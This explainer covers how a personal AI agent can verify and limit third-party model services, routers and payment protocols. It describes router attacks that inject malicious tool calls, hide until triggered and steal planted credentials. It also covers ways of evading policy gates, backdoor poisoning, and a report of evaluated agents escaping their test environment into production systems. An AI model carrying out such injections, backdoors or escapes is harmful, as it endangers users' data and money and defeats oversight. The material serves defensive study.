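Gemini-2.5-flash showed the largest loss of quality, even though it passed the identity test at all three resellers. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% through Google's official service to about 37% through the resellers, and its accuracy on a test of legal reasoning fell by 40 to 43 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to cut costs. For someone who needs a lease reviewed, this loss of accuracy is as bad as a false model name. Price did not predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost.

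All of this concerns three resellers in late 2025, so the 45.83% is not an estimate for AI services in general.

### Routers that alter or copy messages

Even when the right model answers, a router can change the answer on its way back. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). They connected a coding agent to its model through each router. The model sends tool calls, which are instructions to use a program or run a command, and the researchers ran the ones that came back through the router on an isolated computer. They also let the routers see planted credentials whose use they could monitor.

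| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behaviour until a trigger occurred | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money from a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers altered tool calls. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an account of the study, notes that most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and that the sample left out services for large companies. The sample could contain more dishonest routers than the table shows, because a router that only copied documents would not appear there.

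A request may also pass through several routers. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the client usually chooses only the first one and can't see the rest. Even if a personal agent connects directly to its own model, it could still expose the lease to a router that the lease-review company uses.

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that a client can use without the model provider's help. The strongest was a policy gate, which blocks commands that download files from unapproved sites or install unapproved packages. It stopped every altered command in the basic test and wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless ones. But an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, for example by placing the malicious file on an approved site.

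Anomaly screening, which looks for unusual commands, caught 89% of the plain alterations but only about half of the disguised ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless commands. The third defence, a log that nobody can edit afterwards, helps the user find out later what data a bad router received, but it doesn't prevent attacks. The tests of all three defences used artificial data, so the figures may not hold for real attacks.

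A later experiment had less favourable results. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, inserted 400 malicious tool calls into the traffic of four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Without extra defences, the agents blocked none of them, even in their more cautious modes. Lists of approved sites and packages stopped 31% to 44%. The gate in the earlier study probably did better because all the attacks in that study involved a suspicious site or package, whereas some of the later ones only planted a bug in the user's code.

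Fu and colleagues also had a second language model review each tool call. This stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and how well the attacker had disguised the change. Between 9% and 53% of the calls the reviewers blocked were harmless. The reviewers connected directly to their own providers, which matters because a router that carries the review can also change the verdict.

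### How a black-box identity test works

A black-box test uses only the questions a tester sends and the answers that come back. Most such tests have the same four steps:

1. Choose prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests. A dishonest seller that recognises a test can answer it with the real model.
2. Send the prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on the tester's own computer or the official provider.
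3. Compare the two sets of answers statistically, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time.
4. Flag the service if the difference is too large to be chance. The tester decides beforehand how often an honest service may fail, usually 5% of the time.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use 100 prompts. For each one they collect a single answer from the service and 100 answers from a local copy of the advertised model. They score every answer by how unexpected its wording is to the local model. At each step the model ranks all possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that actually follows. The service's answer then gets a position among the 100 reference answers:

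r = (B + U × E) / 100

B is the number of reference answers with a lower score, E is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 37 reference answers score lower, four score the same and U is 0.5, then r is 0.39.

If the service uses the advertised model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With n prompts, the test sorts the values of r from lowest to highest and measures how far they are from even spacing:

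ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

If the service runs a different model, the scores of its answers tend to bunch together, for example near 1 when the local model assigns all the answers low probability. This makes ω² larger. The tester flags the service if one running the promised model would produce a value at least that large less than 5% of the time.

The test is good at detecting a completely different model, but a seller can also save money by running a compressed copy of the right one. Zhu and colleagues measured the detection rate as the share of substituted answers rose from 0% to 100%, then averaged the results. The average was 39% to 64% for copies compressed to 4 bits per number, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies. The test would also flag 5% of honest services, so it was useless against the copies at the bottom of that range.

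### Partial substitution and hidden prompts

A seller who wants to avoid detection can use the cheap model for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this case. It also allows for honest differences between sellers, who choose their own settings for how varied or repetitive the model's wording is. Each answer gets the score

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

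where s is how surprising each token is to the advertised model, H is how surprising the model would expect it to be, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. The test then adjusts one setting of the local model, its temperature, until the scores in the whole batch balance out at about zero. An honest seller's settings affect all the answers, so this step removes most of their effect. Answers from a substitute model still stand out, and the test counts those with z above 3.

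If a seller uses another model for 10% of 200 answers, about 20 answers are substitutes. The test flagged a seller when more than five to eight answers stood out, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers set these limits by simulating honest sellers with 16 to 19 different configurations. None of the 26 real endpoints they classed as honest failed more than 6.9% of the audits.

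The *API-TAIL* test detected 10% substitution in at least 69% of audits for 13 of the 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. It did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. For one seller of that version, it detected almost nothing in longer answers. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Under the same conditions, the rank-based test never detected 10% substitution in short answers, but this comparison isn't independent because it comes from *API-TAIL*, which introduced the competing test.

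Sellers may also add a system prompt, which is instructions that the model reads before the customer's message. Many do so for innocent reasons, but the added text changes the wording of the answers and can make an honest seller appear to be cheating. One endpoint that openly adds a system prompt failed 79% of the *API-TAIL* audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by ignoring the wording and looking at which tools a model chooses. The test gives the model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could all do the job. Models have stable preferences among such tools because of their training. The test repeats each of 20 situations 50 times in random order, then compares how often the service and the reference pick each tool. It shuffles the two sets of results together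 1,000 times to find out how large a difference chance could produce.

| Test | Requests to the service | Detection | False alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | Good for a different model, poor for 8-bit copies | Set at 5%, but 8 of 15 with an added system prompt | Needs a local copy of the model |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | 10% substitution in at least 69% of audits, for 13 of 16 combinations | At most 6.9% on ordinary endpoints, 79% to 99% on one with a system prompt | Can miss an older version of the same model |
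| *AgentProv* | 1,000 | All 630 pairs of different models | 0 of 36, or 1 of 15 with an added system prompt | Can miss a seller that uses the real model about half the time |

Wang and colleagues report a 7% false-alarm rate for added system prompts, but this is one error in 15 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30%. An adapted version of LLMmap made three errors in the same trials. Hidden prompts might therefore explain some of the mismatches at the unofficial resellers.

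The tests also give conflicting results on real services. Across nine endpoints for open models at OpenRouter, a large router company, *AgentProv* found a significant difference at two, while the rank-based test found one at seven. Nobody outside these companies knows which test was right. Wang and colleagues also compared nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter with OpenAI's official service, and all nine matched. This offers some reassurance about resellers that publish where they send requests.

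A simpler check, comparing token counts, can reveal a hidden prompt. Sellers usually report how many tokens they processed, and the tester can count the tokens in the original message. If the seller's count is 25 higher, the seller has probably added text. In a scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% deviated from the model's official format. The comparison doesn't reveal what the added text says.

Few users would pay for 1,000 test requests just to have one lease reviewed, but the company behind the personal agent can run the tests for all its users and share the results among their agents. The company would have to repeat the tests, since a seller can change models the day after passing. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test questions into normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests.

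### Attestation and signed responses

With attestation, a client can check the software before sending any private data. The service runs its program in an enclave, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the hardware maker. The signed statement also includes the enclave's encryption key and a fresh random number from the client, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The client checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and sends the data only if everything matches.

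The added delay is small compared with a call to a model, which typically takes about a second. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a router that handles readable messages only inside an enclave. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, 2 of them from the enclave, and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request, about the size of a scanned lease. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. The router blocked all four kinds of attack in Liu and colleagues' study, including those that wait for a trigger, because its operator could no longer read or rewrite the messages.

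The client still has to trust several parties:

- The platform's maker, since researchers have broken into enclaves before.
- Whoever examined the program and confirmed that the fingerprint belongs to it. Xie and colleagues kept the sensitive part to 851 lines to make this easier. In a small trial, two AI coding agents found eight and ten of ten flaws that the researchers had planted.
- The authorities that issue web certificates, because the enclave relies on them to recognise the model provider.
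- The model provider, which receives the readable message and could still use a different model.

The router's operator can also see the size and timing of encrypted messages, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct text from these.

To prove which model answers, the provider has to run the model on attested hardware. Some companies offer this, but customers can use only the models those companies host. A lease-review company would also have to put its own software and instructions in the enclave and let an outsider examine them. If it keeps them secret, the fingerprint shows only that the program hasn't changed. That would still let the agent rely on the company's past record without worrying that a new program had replaced the old one.

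Signed responses would let the client detect changes to an answer without special hardware in the router. Under a proposal by Liu and colleagues, the model provider would sign the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the client. If a router changed any of these, the signature would no longer match. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the researchers found no major provider that offers this. The signature would cover each answer, whereas a signed agent card covers only the service's description of itself. Signing responses would not stop a router from copying the lease, and the client would still have to trust the provider about which model ran.

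*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a mark in the reasoning summary that a model may show with its answer. The provider uses a small add-on that makes each model use a secret set of words slightly more often, and an auditor who knows the set counts those words. The method needs the provider's cooperation and verifies only the summary, so a dishonest provider could write the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

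Cryptographic proofs of inference would remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that those numbers produced the answer. But creating the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The 2024 paper "zkLLM" reported needing up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A system a hundred times faster would still take up to nine seconds per proof, for a model much smaller than the leading ones. That might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but it would be slow and expensive for every message in a conversation.

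### What a known model can still hide

Even with proof that the lease-review company uses the model it advertises, the agent can't see the company's system prompt, which may instruct the model to play down problems. *AgentProv* would probably miss such an instruction because it tolerates small changes to the system prompt to avoid false alarms about honest companies. Attestation would reveal the instruction only if the instruction were part of the program that an outsider had examined.

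The company behind the personal agent can look for such instructions with trial leases containing invented names and a few planted problems. If a service overlooks a hidden fee in one lease out of five, ten trial leases have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of revealing at least one miss. The trial leases have to change regularly. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools, the small model passed their test on situations from its training but failed on new ones.

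Trial leases are much less useful against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Someone can plant one by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) cites work by Souly and colleagues showing that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples however large the model is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that customised models on public download sites can carry backdoors. An honest lease-review company could download such a model for legal work and never know. Attestation would not reveal the backdoor, because it would only confirm which model the company was running.

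If the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 leases, the chance that n randomly chosen trial leases include it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Trial leases | Chance of including the trigger |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that the tester recognises a bad result. If only one in ten bad results is obvious, the tester needs about 300,000 trial leases for a 95% chance of noticing one. A statistical identity test would do no better, because it flags a service only after several unusual answers. A single triggered answer among 200 would be well below the limit of five to eight in *API-TAIL*. Meanwhile, a company that reviewed 100,000 real leases a year would harm about ten customers.

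An attacker can also choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. One of the routers in the study by Liu and colleagues behaved well for its first 50 requests, and another attacked only agents that ran commands without asking the user. For a lease, the trigger might be a genuine bank account number. Trial leases with invented numbers would never set it off, but the real lease would unless the agent removed the bank details first.

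## Limiting what the service learns and may do

A service with a good record and clean test results may still be hostile, so the agent should limit the possible damage before it sends anything. It can control what data the service receives, what the service may do in the user's name, and how much money the service can access. Data needs the most care, because a user can revoke an access token or dispute a payment but can't undo a leak.

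### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. A tenant expects a lawyer to read the whole lease, but would object if the lawyer told a furniture shop about the new flat. Later versions of the theory describe a flow by five features: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what conditions the recipient gets it. Changing any of these can make a proper flow improper. An agent therefore cannot decide whether the rent is private until it knows who would receive the figure and why.

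The theory depends on shared norms, and people have hardly begun to form expectations about lease-review software. An agent can still turn it into a procedure:

1. List the facts that the subtask needs, starting from the user's question instead of the document.
2. Remove everything else, and replace exact values with the vaguest ones that still answer the question.
3. Split the work if different parts need different facts.
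4. Ask the user about any fact that seems both useful and sensitive.

A2A gives little help with limiting what a service learns. *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (Data Protection Report, June 2025) criticised the specification for having no privacy fields, only a closing line of advice to follow privacy law and minimise sensitive data. The personal agent has to filter the data itself before sending its first message, because it can't count on a service to remove unneeded details from the lease before forwarding it to other services.

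### The lease before and after

Suppose the user wants to know whether the lease permits subletting, whether the security deposit is legal, and how much notice to give. The agent can prepare the lease as follows.

| In the lease | What the reviewer receives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names of tenant and landlord | "The tenant", "the landlord" | The answers don't depend on who they are |
| Street address and flat number | The city | Rental rules can differ between cities |
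| Rent of 1,140 euros, security deposit of 3,420 euros | "Security deposit of three months' rent" | Many countries limit the deposit to a multiple of the rent |
| Two years from 1 March 2027 | "Fixed term of 24 months" | The length affects the notice period |
| Landlord's bank details | Nothing | No question concerns them |
| Clauses on subletting and notice | The full wording | The exact words decide what the tenant may do |
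| Permission to fit a stairlift for the tenant's mother | Depends on the user | It may affect who pays for repairs, but it reveals a relative's health |

A clause that reads "Jana Novak shall pay 1,140 euros by the third of each month to the account below" becomes "The tenant shall pay the rent by the third of each month". The agent keeps a private list matching the labels to the real names, so it can put the names back when the review arrives. It should send plain text instead of the original PDF, because a PDF can contain its author's name or text that is still readable under a black bar.

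Generalising can remove details the reviewer needs. If the city limits rent per square metre, the reviewer can't check the limit without the rent and the size of the flat. The agent can calculate the rent per square metre itself and send only that figure, or it can give the question to a second service that never sees the clauses. But splitting a contract can separate clauses that refer to one another, and using more services raises the chance that at least one is hostile. If each has a 2% chance of being hostile, the chance for two services is almost 4%. Splitting therefore makes sense only if each part is much less sensitive than the whole.

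The user should decide whether the agent sends the stairlift clause. The agent could ask, "May I send the clause about the stairlift, without saying who needs it?"

### Experiments with filtering

In *PAPILLON* (2024), an early system of this kind, a small model on the user's computer rewrites a request without its private details and sends it to a stronger commercial model. The small model then combines the answer with the details it held back. On real chatbot conversations containing personal information, the best version kept answer quality high for 85.5% of requests and leaked 7.5% of the private details. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model studies a system's mistakes and rewrites its instructions. Applied to a system of this kind with the small model Qwen3-8B, this method raised a combined score for quality and privacy on the same test from about 81 to 92 out of 100.

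*PAPILLON* filters a single request, but an outside service can ask follow-up questions and collect one harmless-looking detail at a time. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested defences for these longer conversations. The assistant in the tests had access to an invented user's finances, health records, identity documents and calendar, and talked to another AI agent that offered travel, housing or insurance. Each of the 864 attacks, run across 12 invented users, tried to extract private details, manipulate the user's choice or make the assistant take an unauthorised action.

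The first firewall sits between the user's records and the assistant. It replaces a home address with "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age with "adult". It never reads the service's messages, so a persuasive message can't change what it releases. The second firewall converts the service's replies into fixed fields, such as a price or a number of bedrooms. A language model wrote the rules for both from earlier conversations. The privacy rules for housing alone took up 203 lines.

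The firewalls reduced the average success rate of privacy attacks across travel, housing and insurance tasks from 85% to 10% for GPT-5 and from 73% to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also tested each firewall separately, using GPT-5 on the travel tasks.

| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Successful manipulation | Task goals covered during privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
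| Filter on the user's data only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed fields for replies only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

Converting the service's replies into a fixed format prevented more leaks than filtering the data did. A service that can't make a persuasive request gets fewer details, even from an assistant that knows all of them. In one example, the service asked for prescription details for a "medical compatibility check", and the conversion removed the request because the travel format had no field for it.

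Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their system with an adaptation of AirGapAgent, an earlier design that either releases a detail in full or blocks it. Privacy attacks succeeded in 67.3% of cases with AirGapAgent and 5.5% with the two firewalls. The difference was smaller for private details that were useful to the task (76.2% against 23.8%). The comparison somewhat favoured the firewalls because it used the same two invented users whose conversations had supplied the rules. This advantage was probably small, since in a separate test GPT-5's leak rate was 6.4% for those users and 9.1% for two others.

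Most of the remaining leaks came from rules that were too generous. The assistant disclosed "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In other cases, a permitted field contained free text that revealed more than the field's name suggested. For example, an insurance field for recent claims also listed specific items and amounts. A lease could leak in the same way if the agent approved a field called "special agreements" without noticing that it mentioned the stairlift.

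The tests used models from 2025, and the same model played both the assistant and the service in each test. The attacks were written in advance, so the results don't show how often an attacker who had studied the rules would succeed. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that rules learned from past conversations reflect what people disclosed, which may differ from what they would approve of on reflection.

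### What the remaining details reveal

Removing the name from a document doesn't make it anonymous. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of people in the United States had a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of birth. The lease has the same problem. Suppose the city has 300,000 rented flats. One in 100 is in the user's postcode area, one in four has three rooms, one in 50 has a rent within a few euros of 1,140, and one in 24 has a lease that starts in the same month. If these features are independent, the expected number of matching flats is

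300,000 / (100 × 4 × 50 × 24) ≈ 0.6

The four details together would probably identify the flat. If the agent gives only the city, the number of rooms and a rent band that covers one flat in five, about 15,000 flats match.

Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their firewall generalises each field separately and doesn't calculate what the fields reveal together. An agent could add this calculation, but it would need realistic figures for how common each detail is. Those figures are harder to get for the wording of a lease. A clause about the opening hours of a shared laundry room could identify the building to anyone who has seen another lease from the same landlord. A stairlift clause suggests a disability even if the agent removes every mention of one.

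Companies can also combine details across requests. The comparison site receives both postcodes and the moving date, and a lease reviewer with the same owner could match them to the redacted lease. Vague answers reveal more if the agent varies them. A service that receives "rent between 1,000 and 1,200 euros" in one conversation and "between 1,100 and 1,300" in the next can work out that the rent is between 1,100 and 1,200.

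The agent should record what it has told each company and judge each new request by how much the company would then know in total. When it gives a range instead of an exact value, it should reuse the same range each time. In A2A, a context identifier groups related tasks, so the agent should start a new context for unrelated work. This makes it harder for a service to link the tasks, unless it recognises the client in some other way. The agent often can't tell which companies share an owner, a router or a data broker, so its record will miss some connections.

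### Permissions that can only narrow

Some subtasks require authority as well as data. If the agent gave a booking service the user's bank password, the service could do anything the user can do with the account. A scoped token prevents this by allowing only specified actions. When the service passes work to another company, it should be able to pass on fewer permissions than it received, but never more.

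Birgisson and colleagues at Google described a simple way to enforce this in *Macaroons* (2014). It uses a keyed checksum called HMAC, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A bank with a secret key k could issue a token and add restrictions like this:

s₀ = HMAC(k, token number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "one payment of at most 900 euros")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "payee: the booking service")

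The bank gives the agent the first restriction and s₁. The agent adds a second restriction naming the payee, calculates s₂, and sends the booking service both restrictions and s₂, but not s₁. The service can add a third restriction, for example that only its card processor may use the token. It can't remove the second restriction, because it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. When the token returns to the bank, the bank repeats the calculation from k and refuses the payment if the result differs or if the payment breaks a restriction.

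This works only if the bank understands every restriction. Anyone who copies the token can also use it within its limits, unless the token is tied to a key that only the rightful holder has. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity systems for AI agents, gives an example of a fuller token that names the user, each agent in the chain, the A2A task, the permitted action and an expiry time, and ties all of these to a key. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. Its current system gives each agent a list of tools it may use, whatever the task, and can require human approval for some of them. The system checks the list at every call, so a user can withdraw a permission without waiting for an old token to expire.

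AGNTCY argues for tying authority to tasks by citing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents trying to solve a benchmark escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The case only partly supports the argument. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw that a narrower token wouldn't have closed, though narrow tokens do limit what an agent can do with any credentials it finds afterwards.

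### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also contained the company's billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had used its own authority to write to a file the user named, which Hardy called the confused deputy problem.

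A booking service that has permission to charge thousands of customers' cards can make the same mistake. If a thief's agent asks it to "charge the deposit to booking 1042", which is someone else's booking, the service may check only whether it is allowed to charge the card. It also needs to check whether the thief's agent is allowed to request the charge. The personal agent can also be the deputy, because it can read the user's mailbox. A service might ask it to "attach the latest bank statement for verification", and the agent could comply using access that the service doesn't have.

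The remedy is to send the permission with the request. If the booking service can charge a card only with a token from that card's owner, the thief's request fails because the thief has no token for booking 1042. Ordinary software can also remove the personal agent's mailbox access while the agent handles a message from the booking service.

A2A makes such checks harder because a request has no field that names the operation. The service infers the operation from free text, so a permission checker has nothing definite to compare with its rules. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the operation, such as "book one removal". The service must use this declaration only to narrow the client's existing permissions. Otherwise the service could become a confused deputy, acting on authority that the client declared but doesn't have.

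### A2A's pause for authorisation

A service may need more authority partway through a task. In A2A, it can pause the task and ask the client for authorisation. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person who can decide. That person knows both the original goal and the exact action to be authorised, whereas a service several steps down the chain may have information only about the action.

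A2A standardises how a service pauses a task to ask for permission, but it doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how the user can withdraw it. The current draft forbids agents to assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task, so a user who approves a 900 euro payment hasn't approved a second one. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes using verifiable credentials during these pauses, so that a service could prove its qualifications or regulatory status before it receives authority.

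The credential should go directly from the bank or other issuer to the company that will use it, outside the chain of messages. Every intermediary that forwards a message can read it and may log it, and a language model that reads it could repeat the credential to someone else. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, nevertheless documents a format in which the client places an access token inside the A2A message. This is convenient between two systems of the same company, but an outside service's delegation chain may contain a router that neither the user nor the service knows about.

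### Short-lived tokens and direct channels

*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) suggests seven changes to how A2A handles sensitive data and payments. Tokens would last between 30 seconds and five minutes, and each would name an exact purpose, such as paying 1,000 dollars to one hotel on one date. The user would confirm sensitive transactions with a fingerprint, a bank login or a code. Private data would go directly from the user to the company that needs it, bypassing the agents in between. A new task state would pause the work until the user agreed to share specified data with a named recipient. To avoid exhausting the user with questions, one approval could cover related payments, such as a flight, a hotel and a taxi. A2A would also support payment rules such as the EU's requirement for strong customer authentication.

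The July 2025 version of the proposal reports one informal experiment. Louck and colleagues told one AI agent to keep a piece of information secret and built a second agent to extract it. The second agent succeeded without advanced techniques, though the proposal gives no success rate. The result supports keeping secrets away from agents altogether, but the experiment didn't test the proposed changes, so it doesn't show how much a five-minute token would help.

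A short lifetime mainly protects against someone who steals a token later, for instance from a log. A service that is hostile from the start can use the token within seconds, so fixing the exact amount and payee and asking the user to confirm matter more against it. The proposal also falls short of its own principle in its holiday example, where the personal agent receives the payment token from the bank and hands it to the booking agent. The token alone isn't enough to move money, though, because the bank first asks the user to verify the payment.

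A2A hasn't adopted the main recommended changes. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* notes that the protocol doesn't enforce short-lived tokens, and Grith's *Google's A2A Protocol Has Zero Defenses Against Prompt Injection* notes that it has no separate state for user consent. A personal agent can still follow most of the advice by requesting short-lived, precisely scoped tokens from issuers that offer them and by asking its user for consent itself.

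### How AP2 authorises a payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed evidence of what the user authorised. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login. The evidence takes the form of mandates, which are signed digital statements. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for the purchase and one for the payment. If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

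1. The agent arranges the purchase with the merchant. The merchant signs the final checkout, including the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises payment by a particular method.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen in a banking app, shows the details to the user and obtains a signature. Ordinary software has to run this screen, because a language model could misstate what the user is signing.
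4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, for example the company behind the user's digital wallet. That company checks it and returns a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The merchant receives the credential and the Checkout Mandate, confirms that the mandate matches the checkout it signed, and starts the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

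A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the signed checkout, connects the two mandates. If someone changes the price from 900 to 990 euros, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the mandate. The hash also limits what the payment companies learn, since it doesn't list the items. A company could try to guess them by calculating hashes for likely purchases, so AP2 requires a type of signature that contains a random element, which gives even identical purchases different hashes.

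The current version of AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user first signs "open" mandates with conditions, such as a budget and the permitted payment methods. These mandates name the agent's public key so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as practical. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The merchant and the credential provider check these against the user's conditions. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm.

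An open mandate could be dangerous if the agent used it twice. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the agent has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. But AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that only the agent enforces is weak protection. The credential provider can better enforce the rule by recording which open mandates it has already honoured.

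Lumar (2026), which tracks how ready websites are for AI agents, still classed AP2 as being in early pilots on 28 July 2026 and found no verified deployment by an outside company. Meanwhile, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that purchases through Meta's shopping agent Muse averaged more than 200 dollars, and that 10 million people in the United States had downloaded the app in 40 days.

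### A rival design

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, puts the limits in the payment token. In its original design, the agent's platform requests a single-use token with an "allowance" that specifies the merchant, the checkout, the maximum amount, the currency and an expiry time. If the booking service tries to charge 990 euros with a token for 900, the payment company refuses the charge.

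AP2 and ACP can both limit the loss from a dishonest merchant to the agreed amount, but they leave different evidence. An AP2 mandate carries a signature that the merchant, the payment companies and a later investigator can all check for themselves. Under ACP, the user confirms the purchase on the platform, so proof of what the user saw depends more on the platform's records. However, ACP requires less of a small merchant, because much of the process resembles an ordinary card payment.

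Other companies are working on related standards. EMVCo, the body behind the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to look up what the consumer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their agent payment protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Meta and Sierra are building a standard for how personal agents interact with businesses, in a project whose members include Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and Instinct (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). Until one of these standards becomes common, an agent can't expect a local removal firm to accept any particular format.

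### Valid payments for bad purchases

A mandate can prove that the user agreed to a payment, or that the payment met conditions the user had signed, but not that the purchase was a good one. Suppose a rigged comparison puts a fraudulent removal firm first. The agent arranges the booking, the user approves the 900-euro payment, and every signature is valid, but no van arrives. The mandate would help the user by showing who received the money and what they promised, but it would also help the fraudster answer any claim that the user never authorised the payment.

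Open mandates leave more room for bad purchases because merchants only have to meet the conditions the user thought of. For example, "Three-room move on 14 March, at most 900 euros in advance" doesn't exclude a firm without insurance. There was a similar gap in the Firewalls experiment, where about three-quarters of the manipulation attempts that still succeeded involved valid offers that passed the format check, mostly for insurance products or extras the user didn't need.

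AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but leaves the procedure for resolving it to others. It also doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. A booking service that sells the removal itself can act as the merchant, but if it is an agent that shops among removal firms, AP2 has no standard way to hand over the user's authority. Delegation chains most need such a standard in this situation.

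### The 900 euro deposit

If the removal firm accepts bookings only through the booking service and the user agrees to use it, the agent has to limit what the service can learn, do and spend.

The service needs the customer's name, the moving date, the moving firm's offer number and a way to send a confirmation. It doesn't need the lease, the user's other appointments or the name of the new landlord. The moving firm needs both street addresses, but the agent can send these directly to the firm once the booking is confirmed. If the service asks for the addresses earlier, postcodes should be enough to confirm the price.

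The agent permits the service to make only one booking, with one firm, and gives it no access to the mailbox. If the service pauses the task to request more authority, the agent asks the user and gets any new credential from the bank. The agent should refuse to read out a security code that arrives by email or text message, because the code could authorise a different transaction.

The wording of a spending cap makes a large difference. Suppose the account contains 6,000 euros.

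| Limit | Most that someone could take | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 euros | Anyone |
| 900 euros per payment | 6,000 euros, in seven payments | Anyone |
| 900 euros in total | 900 euros | Anyone |
| One payment of 900 euros to the booking service, today only | 900 euros | The booking service |

The bank or card issuer has to enforce the cap, because an instruction to the agent's model doesn't protect the user if someone tricks the model. With AP2, the user would see the final checkout and sign both mandates, so the agent wouldn't need an open mandate. Without AP2, a single-use card number with a 900 euro limit gives similar protection against overcharging, but leaves no signed record of what the user agreed to buy. If the issuer can also restrict the number to one merchant, a thief who copies it can't spend the money elsewhere. A bank transfer is less suitable for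 now, because AP2's documentation lists real-time transfers as a future addition.

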